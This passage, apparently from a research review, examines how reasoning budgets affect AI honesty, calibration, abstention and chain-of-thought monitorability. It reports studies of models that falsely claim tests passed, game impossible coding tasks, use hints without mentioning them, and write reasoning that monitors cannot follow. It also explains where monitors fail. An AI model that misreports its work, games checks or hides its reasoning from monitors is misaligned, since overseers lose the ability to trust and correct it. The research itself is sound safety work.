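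Morales and colleagues also did not test what happens when tokens are limited. A model that uses 600 tokens on a lie when it has plenty might manage an adequate lie with 100. To learn whether a tighter limit makes models more honest, researchers would have to vary the limit and measure how often the models lie. Yuan and colleagues came closer to that design, and in their dilemmas the models were least honest when they could not reason at all.

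### Costly lies and cheap ones

Whether more reasoning makes a model more honest probably depends on how much work the falsehood takes. To invent a test log, a coding assistant needs plausible test names, running times and results that agree with the code. It can falsely claim "All tests pass" without any of that work, and the claim takes far fewer tokens than running the tests.

Suppose the repair is done and the assistant can finish in one of four ways, with invented token counts:

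| How the assistant finishes | Tokens | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all the tests and reports the results | 10,000 | Yes |
| Invents a detailed test log | 2,000 | No |
| Writes "All tests pass" without running them | 10 | No |
| Writes "I did not run the other tests" | 10 | Yes |

An assistant with only 1,000 tokens left can't run the tests or invent a convincing log. It can still falsely say that it ran them or admit that it didn't, and both statements take about the same number of tokens. The choice therefore depends on what training rewarded, not on the budget. A reward based only on whether the work looks complete favours the false statement.

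If a user requires the test log in the report, an assistant can't just claim that it ran the tests. With 1,000 tokens left, it would have to admit that it didn't run them, but with 5,000 it could invent the log. A somewhat larger budget therefore makes lying possible before it makes running the tests possible. Software that attaches the real log automatically would remove the opportunity to invent one at any budget.

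The human experiments fit this distinction loosely. Time pressure reduced lying where people first had to notice the opportunity or work out the lie, as in Konrad's lottery and Capraro's game. It did not reduce lying in the die game, where everyone knows what lie to tell. Pinker's *Time Pressure Can Squeeze the Truth* describes research by John Protzko in which people lied more about themselves when rushed, apparently because they gave the answer the questioner wanted to hear. A model's claim that it has finished a task is also the answer the user wants to hear.

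It takes little compute for a model to invent an article summary, as in Nishimura-Gasparian's data-entry test, or to claim without justification that "all tests pass". So does a confident guess, which uses no more tokens than an honest "I don't know".

Cheap falsehoods also complicate any comparison of effort settings, because a model that does more of its work has less to lie about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant handles 100 repairs at each setting:

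| Effort | Repairs with skipped tests | False claims that all tests passed | False claims per skipped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| High | 5 | 3 | 60% |

At high effort, users would see 3 false reports instead of 10, because the assistant would skip the tests less often. But when it did skip them, it would be more than twice as likely to hide it. A researcher who counted only false reports would wrongly conclude that more effort made the model more honest.

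## Guessing and admitting uncertainty at different effort levels

A lucky guess looks the same as an answer the model had good grounds for, so a single answer can't show whether the model guessed without saying it was uncertain. Researchers look for this across many answers, and different ways of measuring it can give opposite impressions of the same model.

### Three measures of hidden uncertainty

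**Calibration error** measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 65% confidence to the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

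A model that is right 70% of the time can get a calibration error of 0 by stating 70% confidence in every answer, but this wouldn't help a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

**Abstention recall** is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. A model that abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions has a recall of 60%. If it also abstains on 20 answerable ones, 75% of its abstentions are justified. A model that always abstains would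 have a recall of 100%, but only half of its abstentions would be justified.

**The share of unknown answers that a model guesses** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get right. Here is an invented case with 100 questions:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 22 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| "I don't know" | 60 | 33 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 45% |
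| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 58% |

Some studies instead report wrong answers as a share of all questions, and both measures go by names like "hallucination rate". They can differ widely. If a model gives 90 right answers and 7 wrong ones and abstains 3 times, it is wrong on 7% of all questions, but it guesses on 70% of the questions it doesn't get right.

### When guessing pays

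When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing, at any compute budget that leaves it some chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep making up facts because training and testing reward guesses in this way. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks score answers instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

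Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, compare three scoring rules, in which a wrong answer scores 0, −1 or −20. Abstaining always scores 0. The table shows the expected score for answering:

| Chance of being right | Wrong answer scores 0 | Wrong answer scores −1 | Wrong answer scores −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −13.70 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −7.40 |
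| 97% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| *Answering is better above* | 0% | 50% | 95.2% |

If a wrong answer scores −1, a model whose chance of being right rises from 30% to 60% with more reasoning should switch from abstaining to answering. So abstaining less at high effort isn't necessarily a fault; it depends on how often the additional answers are right.

### Evidence that longer reasoning helps

Jurayj and colleagues tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They used budget forcing to fix the reasoning length at values between 500 and 8,000 tokens. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the digits of its answer, and discarded answers with confidence below a threshold.

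With more reasoning, the DeepSeek model's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even as it solved more problems. At a high confidence threshold, the accuracy of the remaining answers sometimes fell as the budget grew, because more answers passed the threshold. The score can still improve. Under the −1 rule, the model scores 3 points if 3 answers pass and all are right, but 14 points if 20 pass and 17 are right.

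Under that rule, discarding answers with confidence below 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. Without the threshold, the two models performed similarly, but with it the DeepSeek model gained much more from large budgets. This doesn't show that either model would admit doubt, because both models always gave an answer and the researchers' software discarded the low-confidence ones.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models state their confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models with related models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode turned off. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. These are the results for two pairs on trivia and other factual questions:

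| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| Reasoning version (R1-Distill) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| Reasoning version (GLM-Z1) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |

On NonambigQA, the reasoning versions were less accurate but better calibrated, so their better calibration did not come from knowing more answers.

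These pairs differ in training as well as in how long they reason. The comparison closest to an effort setting is Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.063 with thinking on and 0.207 with it off. However, the published figures for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying error, so this comparison is unreliable.

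Better evidence comes from models without reasoning training. Yoon and colleagues kept GLM-4's weights the same and changed only its reasoning, by showing it three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning before each question. Its calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter more for calibration than its length. When the researchers removed the alternatives and reversals from R1-Distill's chains of thought, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Adding "Wait" to make the models reason longer did not reliably improve calibration.

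### Evidence that it doesn't

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, while others have a false premise or no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training usually covers.

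They then interrupted s1.1, a later version of s1, after 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. As the budget grew, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and fell on another. A version of DeepSeek-R1 followed the same trend, while changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. Another language model judged which responses counted as abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences may not mean much.

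Models may also guess when they have to recall facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search tools on three sets of questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed.

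Some models attempted more questions at higher effort. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions gpt-oss-20b answered wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had skipped at lower effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not right answers. More effort therefore led gpt-oss-20b to guess more often and Grok-3 mini to guess less often, while barely changing either model's factual knowledge.

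Prompt wording also had a large effect. When told to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on over 80% of questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction for those two models.

In one chain of thought, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and invented details to support this wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers on SimpleQA first appear 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the high-effort chains are much longer. If they are eight times as long, the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and more text follows it.

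Zhao and colleagues also explain the flat accuracy theoretically. If a fact can't be inferred from anything else, as with a stranger's birthday, thinking longer can't give a model information about it that it didn't already have. But a model may have stored a fact that it can't recall immediately. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Thinking recovered up to 65% of the facts that they couldn't recall directly. Both results can be true if models retrieve most of what they can early in their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that turning thinking on can help even when adding more of it doesn't.

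*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could predict how confident scientists were in 300 statements from United Nations climate reports. The scientists had rated their confidence as low, medium, high or very high, and the models couldn't see the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the right rating 41.7% of the time without reasoning and 45.0% of the time at its best reasoning budget, somewhere between 64 and 192 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. It overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens.

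The early gain is only ten statements out of 300 and could easily be due to chance, though the later drop is larger. More importantly, the test measures how well a model estimates experts' confidence, not its own. A model could overrate the evidence for a climate claim and still correctly assign low confidence to its prediction.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the climate reports are online, with the confidence labels printed after the statements, so the model may have found the answers there.

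### Why the results conflict

| Study | Questions | How reasoning varied | Measure of doubt | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Researchers fixed the length | Probability of the answer's digits | Better |
| Yoon and colleagues | Facts, mathematics and other subjects | Different models, or interrupted reasoning | Confidence the model had to state | Better, but not from adding "Wait" |
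| Kirichenko and colleagues | Unanswerable questions | Different models, or interrupted reasoning | Abstention in the final answer | Mostly flat or worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | Factual recall | Effort settings, token budgets or added "Wait" | "I don't know" as the final answer | Mostly flat or worse |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Climate and cancer research | Token budgets | Predicted confidence of experts | Mostly worse |

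Differences in subject matter partly explain the conflicting results. In mathematics, a model can use extra tokens to check an answer by another method, which may expose an error. When it tries to recall a date without search, it can only consult the same memory again, and it may produce convincing support for a mistake. But subject matter can't explain everything, since Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on trivia, and Kirichenko and colleagues found less abstention in mathematics.

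More importantly, the studies differ in whether the model had to act on its doubt. Jurayj's software discarded low-confidence answers, and Yoon's prompt required the model to state its confidence. In the studies by Kirichenko and Zhao, the model itself had to decide to withhold an answer. A model could be 40% confident, report this accurately when asked, and still present its answer as fact when nobody asks.

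There is some direct evidence for this gap. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Extra reasoning may improve these models' confidence estimates without making the models more likely to share them with the user.

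Training probably affects whether a model admits uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training and found that abstention fell in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the prediction that a model won't admit uncertainty if it isn't rewarded for doing so. In the same study, models abstained more than they did by default when a prompt described when not to answer.

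Whether the model is cut off or stops by itself also matters. A model interrupted after 512 tokens may express doubt only because it has not yet settled on an answer. A model at a high effort setting usually stops by itself, often once it has found an answer to give. Both effects would make abstention fall as reasoning gets longer, even if the model's judgment of its own knowledge stayed the same.

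None of these five studies told a model the penalty for a wrong answer and then varied that penalty. Jurayj and colleagues changed it only when they scored the results, so their experiment can't show whether a model would weigh the penalty as a rational agent would.

### Confidence when reasoning is cut short

A model that hits a token limit may have to answer before it has finished thinking, so its user needs an accurate statement of its uncertainty more than usual. Yoon and colleagues tested this by stopping models after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of their reasoning, and asking each time for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they reasoned, although their accuracy changed little. R1-Distill's calibration error on NonambigQA fell from 0.359 with no reasoning to 0.195 after the full chain. A tight cap can therefore make a model overconfident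 even on questions where the cap barely reduces accuracy.

Yoon and colleagues interrupted existing models but did not train them to report confidence early. A developer could do so by stopping the reasoning at random points during training and penalizing the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). This is the Brier score, one of the measures in their study. Suppose a model interrupted after 500 tokens has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If it states 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21, the minimum. Training would therefore reward the model for reporting lower confidence when a short budget makes it less likely to be right, although the model would still have to learn to recognise when that is the case.

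### Guessing in current models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's net score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, but not abstentions. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

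In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 but the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. For Gemini 4 Argon, the equivalent of Carbon's 11% was 4%.

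OpenAI's models guess much more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, also at max effort, while accuracy rose by four points. The September and November figures aren't directly comparable, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy between the two reports. But the drop from 92% to 51% shows that guessing can differ greatly between models at the same named setting.

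Comparisons of one model at two settings show much smaller differences. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. Fable 5.1's accuracy in the autumn version was 67% at xhigh and 68% at max. In April, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 56% at high and 57% at xhigh. Differences of one point could come from rounding or chance. Each model was also compared at neighbouring settings near the top of the range, so these comparisons don't show whether the models would guess more or less at low effort.

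## Whether longer written reasoning reveals more of how an answer was reached

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a model can write down its doubts while it reasons and then leave them out of its answer. A larger budget gives readers of the chain of thought more text, but the extra text may not mention what decided the answer. The best way to test whether longer reasoning reveals more is to vary only how much the same trained model writes. Few researchers have done this, and their work builds on older tests of whether written reasoning is faithful at all.

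### Two tests from 2023

Suppose every example question in a prompt has (A) as its right answer, and a model then picks (A) for a new question it would otherwise have answered differently. The pattern changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used examples biased in this way in 2023. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the answers followed the bias, but the reasoning gave other explanations.

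Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model that predated reasoning models and whose chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They cut each chain off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, made the model answer each time, and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. If it already matched after the first sentence, the remaining sentences had probably not affected it.

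The table gives results for four of the researchers' eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reliance score is the average share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

| Questions | Reliance on reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
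| Easy school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the answer it would have given without reasoning. On the logic questions, its reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead. It was clearly using the written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made little difference. This suggests that the model wasn't using the extra tokens for hidden computation or storing information in its choice of words.

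Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models also relied on their reasoning less for easier sums. A model that can answer a question immediately has little need for its chain of thought, so the chain may reveal little about how it reached the answer.

The cutting test, which cuts off a model's written reasoning early to see whether the answer changes, has a weakness on today's long chains of thought. If the model has already found its answer, cutting off repeated checks won't change it. TRACE, Wang and colleagues' detector for gamed answers, has the same weakness. The cutting test also doesn't show whether the written reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer.

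### Hints that models used but didn't mention

In 2025, Anthropic applied the hint test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and others put it in what looked like data about the question. One hint told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer.

When the models used a hint to answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%.

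The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint that points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

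Anthropic also tested whether a model would mention hints more often after learning to use its reasoning better on hard mathematics and programming problems. The share of hints it mentioned at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to where it started, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

The chains of thought that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions. Question difficulty could explain the extra length, because Anthropic also found that models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, which usually take more reasoning. Inventing a justification for a wrong answer may also take more words than admitting to a hint. The comparison can't separate these explanations or establish that longer reasoning makes a model less faithful.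 It also doesn't show what would happen if the same model had a larger budget for the same question.

The share of hints that models mention varies widely between studies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers from 12 open reasoning models that misleading hints had influenced. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. It acknowledged the hint in both in the remaining 32% or so, which means the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases. This is far above Anthropic's figures, though the studies used different models. In both studies, a hint could change an answer without being mentioned in it.

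An omission may also mean that the model wrote down only some of its reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes testing for this by having the model answer the same question many times. Suppose ten answers follow a hint and two of their chains of thought mention it. One chain picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint, while five picked at random have a 78% chance of including at least one that does. The paper recommends repeated answers over a larger token budget because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue may change its behavior.

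Sampling several answers can show that a model is able to mention a hint. But someone who reads only one of the eight chains of thought that don't mention the hint still can't tell that it influenced the answer.

### Testing what a monitor can work out

A chain of thought doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows arithmetic can still follow the reasoning. But even a complete chain of thought is no use to a monitor that can't read the language it's written in, such as French.

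For this reason, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how well a monitor could detect particular facts about a model's behaviour. They did this at OpenAI with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind | What the researchers set up | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own guess at the diagnosis | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
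| Process | They pose a problem with only a few known routes to the solution | Signs that the model took one of those routes |
| Outcome | They arrange a task so that the result gives the behaviour away | The behaviour itself, such as gaming a test |

In one process problem, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it using the theory of relativity. If the model gets the right speed, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of this. In an outcome test, the model gets a programming task that is impossible to complete, so if its program passes the tests, the model must have gamed them.

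The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking at high effort. Its score is the share of positive cases it flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears (the true negative rate). For example, a monitor that flags 80 of 100 gamed responses and clears 95 of 100 honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

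This score is better than F1, the measure in the TRACE experiments, for comparing effort settings because it doesn't depend on how common gaming is. A monitor that flags 99% of gamed responses and 1% of honest ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the responses are gamed. If only 100 in 10,000 are gamed, it flags 99 gamed responses and 99 honest ones, and its F1 falls to 0.66. The product is 0.98 in both cases. Since effort changes how often models game tests, F1 could change between settings even if the reasoning was equally easy to monitor. People who use the monitor still have to deal with the false alarms, which make up half of all alarms in the second case.

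Hint tests need an adjustment because researchers can't tell which individual answers a hint caused. In an example from the paper, a model guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time even without a hint. When given the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, which is 71% of the 85. A monitor therefore gets the full score for catching positives if it flags at least 71% of these answers, although the hint caused 94% of them. Researchers can't observe the 94% in a real test, so the scoring is lenient in such cases.

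Chance can also distort these scores. Even when a hint has no effect on the answers to a question, the hinted answer will be more common with the hint about half the time. The original paper included such questions. In their 2026 article, Guan and colleagues correct for this by collecting 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, using 60% of them to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, and calculating the score from the rest. Without this correction, a hint's loss of influence at one effort setting can be mistaken for a loss of monitorability.

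### Higher scores with longer reasoning

Guan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at several effort settings and found that monitors tended to score higher as the chains of thought grew longer. Monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answer did much worse than those that saw only its chain of thought, and monitors that saw both generally did best. Scores were generally low when the chains were short, so a budget that makes a model reason briefly can also make its behaviour harder to check.

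The researchers also tested three models from other developers on the evaluations that didn't require tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, which is consistent with how rarely it mentioned hints in Anthropic's study. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret other OpenAI models' reasoning more easily.

Length alone doesn't make reasoning informative. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write reasoning from which its later actions would be hard to predict. Its score fell, at first mainly because its chains of thought got shorter. Then their length levelled off but the score kept falling, and some chains contained only filler words such as "Weasel".

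### False claims that need no reasoning

Monitors were worst at catching misbehaviour in a set of tasks that models could not complete because an image was missing or every tool call failed. The misbehaviour was falsely claiming to have done the task or failing to disclose that it was impossible. Monitors missed real cases of this, whereas in the other outcome tests the few cases they seemed to miss turned out on inspection to be probable labelling errors.

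Guan and colleagues suggest that the models didn't need to reason in order to lie. Gaming a programming test takes some planning, which a model is likely to write down, but claiming to have read a missing chart takes none, as with the coding assistant's "all tests pass". The claim may first appear in the final report, so more reasoning beforehand might not expose it. The log of tool calls is probably a better place to look, because it would show that every call had failed.

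Some reasoning is hard to monitor even though the model's answer depends on it, as with the medical diagnoses influenced by a patient's sex. In that study, Bürger and colleagues extended Guan's score to cover only answers that depend on the chain of thought, and asked monitors to identify only the key influences on each answer, but monitoring still failed.

### How both findings about length can be true

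Anthropic found that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer, while OpenAI found that longer chains were easier to monitor. But Anthropic compared different answers, and OpenAI compared the same models at different effort settings. Here is an invented case in which a model follows a hint on 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: average tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 |
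| Easy questions: hint mentioned | 40% | 60% |
| Hard questions: average tokens | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Hard questions: hint mentioned | 10% | 20% |
| Average length when the hint is mentioned | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Average length when it isn't | 2,200 | 4,667 |
| **Hint mentioned overall** | **25%** | **40%** |

At both effort settings, the reasoning chains that omit the hint are longer than those that mention it, because more of them come from hard questions. But higher effort makes the model mention the hint more often on both easy and hard questions, and this comparison between settings is the relevant one for choosing an effort setting.

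The studies also measured different things. Anthropic counted how often a model mentioned the hint, but a monitor can sometimes infer that a hint mattered even when the model doesn't mention it, for example if the reasoning consistently supports one option until it abruptly switches to another.

More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models' reasoning disclosed an influence on their answers at different effort settings. The experiment gave open models questions with clues to the user's views. In one, the model had to respond to a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a profile or a set of emails revealed the user's politics. The clue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated or only implied the user's preference. Another model then checked whether the chain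 of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue.

The main measure was the share of all answers that followed the user's preference without a recorded decision to do so. For gpt-oss-120b, this share fell by 5 to 12 percentage points from medium to high effort, depending on how the clue appeared. Among answers that followed the preference, the share with a recorded decision rose with effort, so the drop didn't come only from the model following the preference less often.

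Other models showed little of this improvement. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no clear change between high and max effort, and Inkling improved clearly in only one of the four versions. Both models were already near the top of their range at the lower setting, so most of the benefit may come from moving away from very short reasoning. Text length could also explain part of the gpt-oss result, because a longer chain gives the checking model more places to find an admission.

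Gema and colleagues also tested how much the chain of thought helped a monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, score how far each response was tailored to the user. When it saw both the actions and the reasoning, the monitor scored a tailored response higher than an untailored one 71–73% of the time. Seeing the reasoning improved this by only one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the clue came from a tool. OpenAI's tests found a much larger benefit. Longer reasoning may therefore help a monitor detect planned gaming much more than it helps it detect a slight bias towards what the user wants to hear.

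### Using more tokens to make a model easier to monitor

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a developer can improve monitoring by raising the effort setting or by using a smaller model that needs more written steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests the second option. The researchers trained a series of models, varying the amount of computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100. They then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and compared them at many effort settings.

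A small model at high effort could match the ability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. It used more computation to do so. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Model and effort | Tokens | Computation per token | Total computation | Tasks solved | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 70% | 0.45 |
| Large, medium | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 74% | 0.60 |
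| Small, high | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 70% | 0.75 |

Using the small model instead of the large one at low effort triples the computation and solves no more tasks. With that much computation, the large model would have solved another 4%, so the developer gives up those tasks for reasoning that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this loss a "monitorability tax" and found it to be small. Users might also have to wait longer for the small model's 12,000 tokens.

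The evidence for this trade-off is limited. The researchers trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. They measured ability in mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects used in training, so a small model might lose more ability on unfamiliar work. The trend does agree with Lanham's older finding that larger models depend less on the reasoning they write.

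Newer models may make this trade less favorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training can also reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. These two abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

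A developer can also ask for more reasoning only when a response looks suspicious. In OpenAI's tests, researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint, and showed the monitor the reasoning the models wrote before replying. This improved detection, especially after low-effort responses, and asking repeatedly improved it further. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less, because the reasoning revealed more than the replies did.

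## What stays visible when models are trained to write less

Training for brevity changes the model itself, whereas a developer who lowers an effort setting can raise it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called the chance to oversee models by reading their reasoning "fragile". Length penalties could threaten that chance because they reward a model for cutting any words that don't help it reach the right answer.

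An observer may need some of those words. If the coding assistant writes "The user suspects the leap years, so I'll start there," the sentence doesn't help with the repair, but it may be the only sign that the user's remark influenced the diagnosis. However, much of a long chain of thought is repeated checking, and a model could save many tokens by cutting only that.

### Predicting the next answer

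Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. Using 2,223 competition mathematics problems, they trained one version of each model with ThinkPrune's hard cap, one with L1's length target and one with the group-relative reward. They ran each L1 version at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the nine trained models gave 15 settings to compare with the originals.

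Nobody can directly observe what determined a model's answer, so the researchers measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model judges whether a patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's description and the first model's answer, and guesses how the first model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the chain of thought and once with it. If *a* is the share of correct guesses, then

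faithfulness = (*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>without</sub>)

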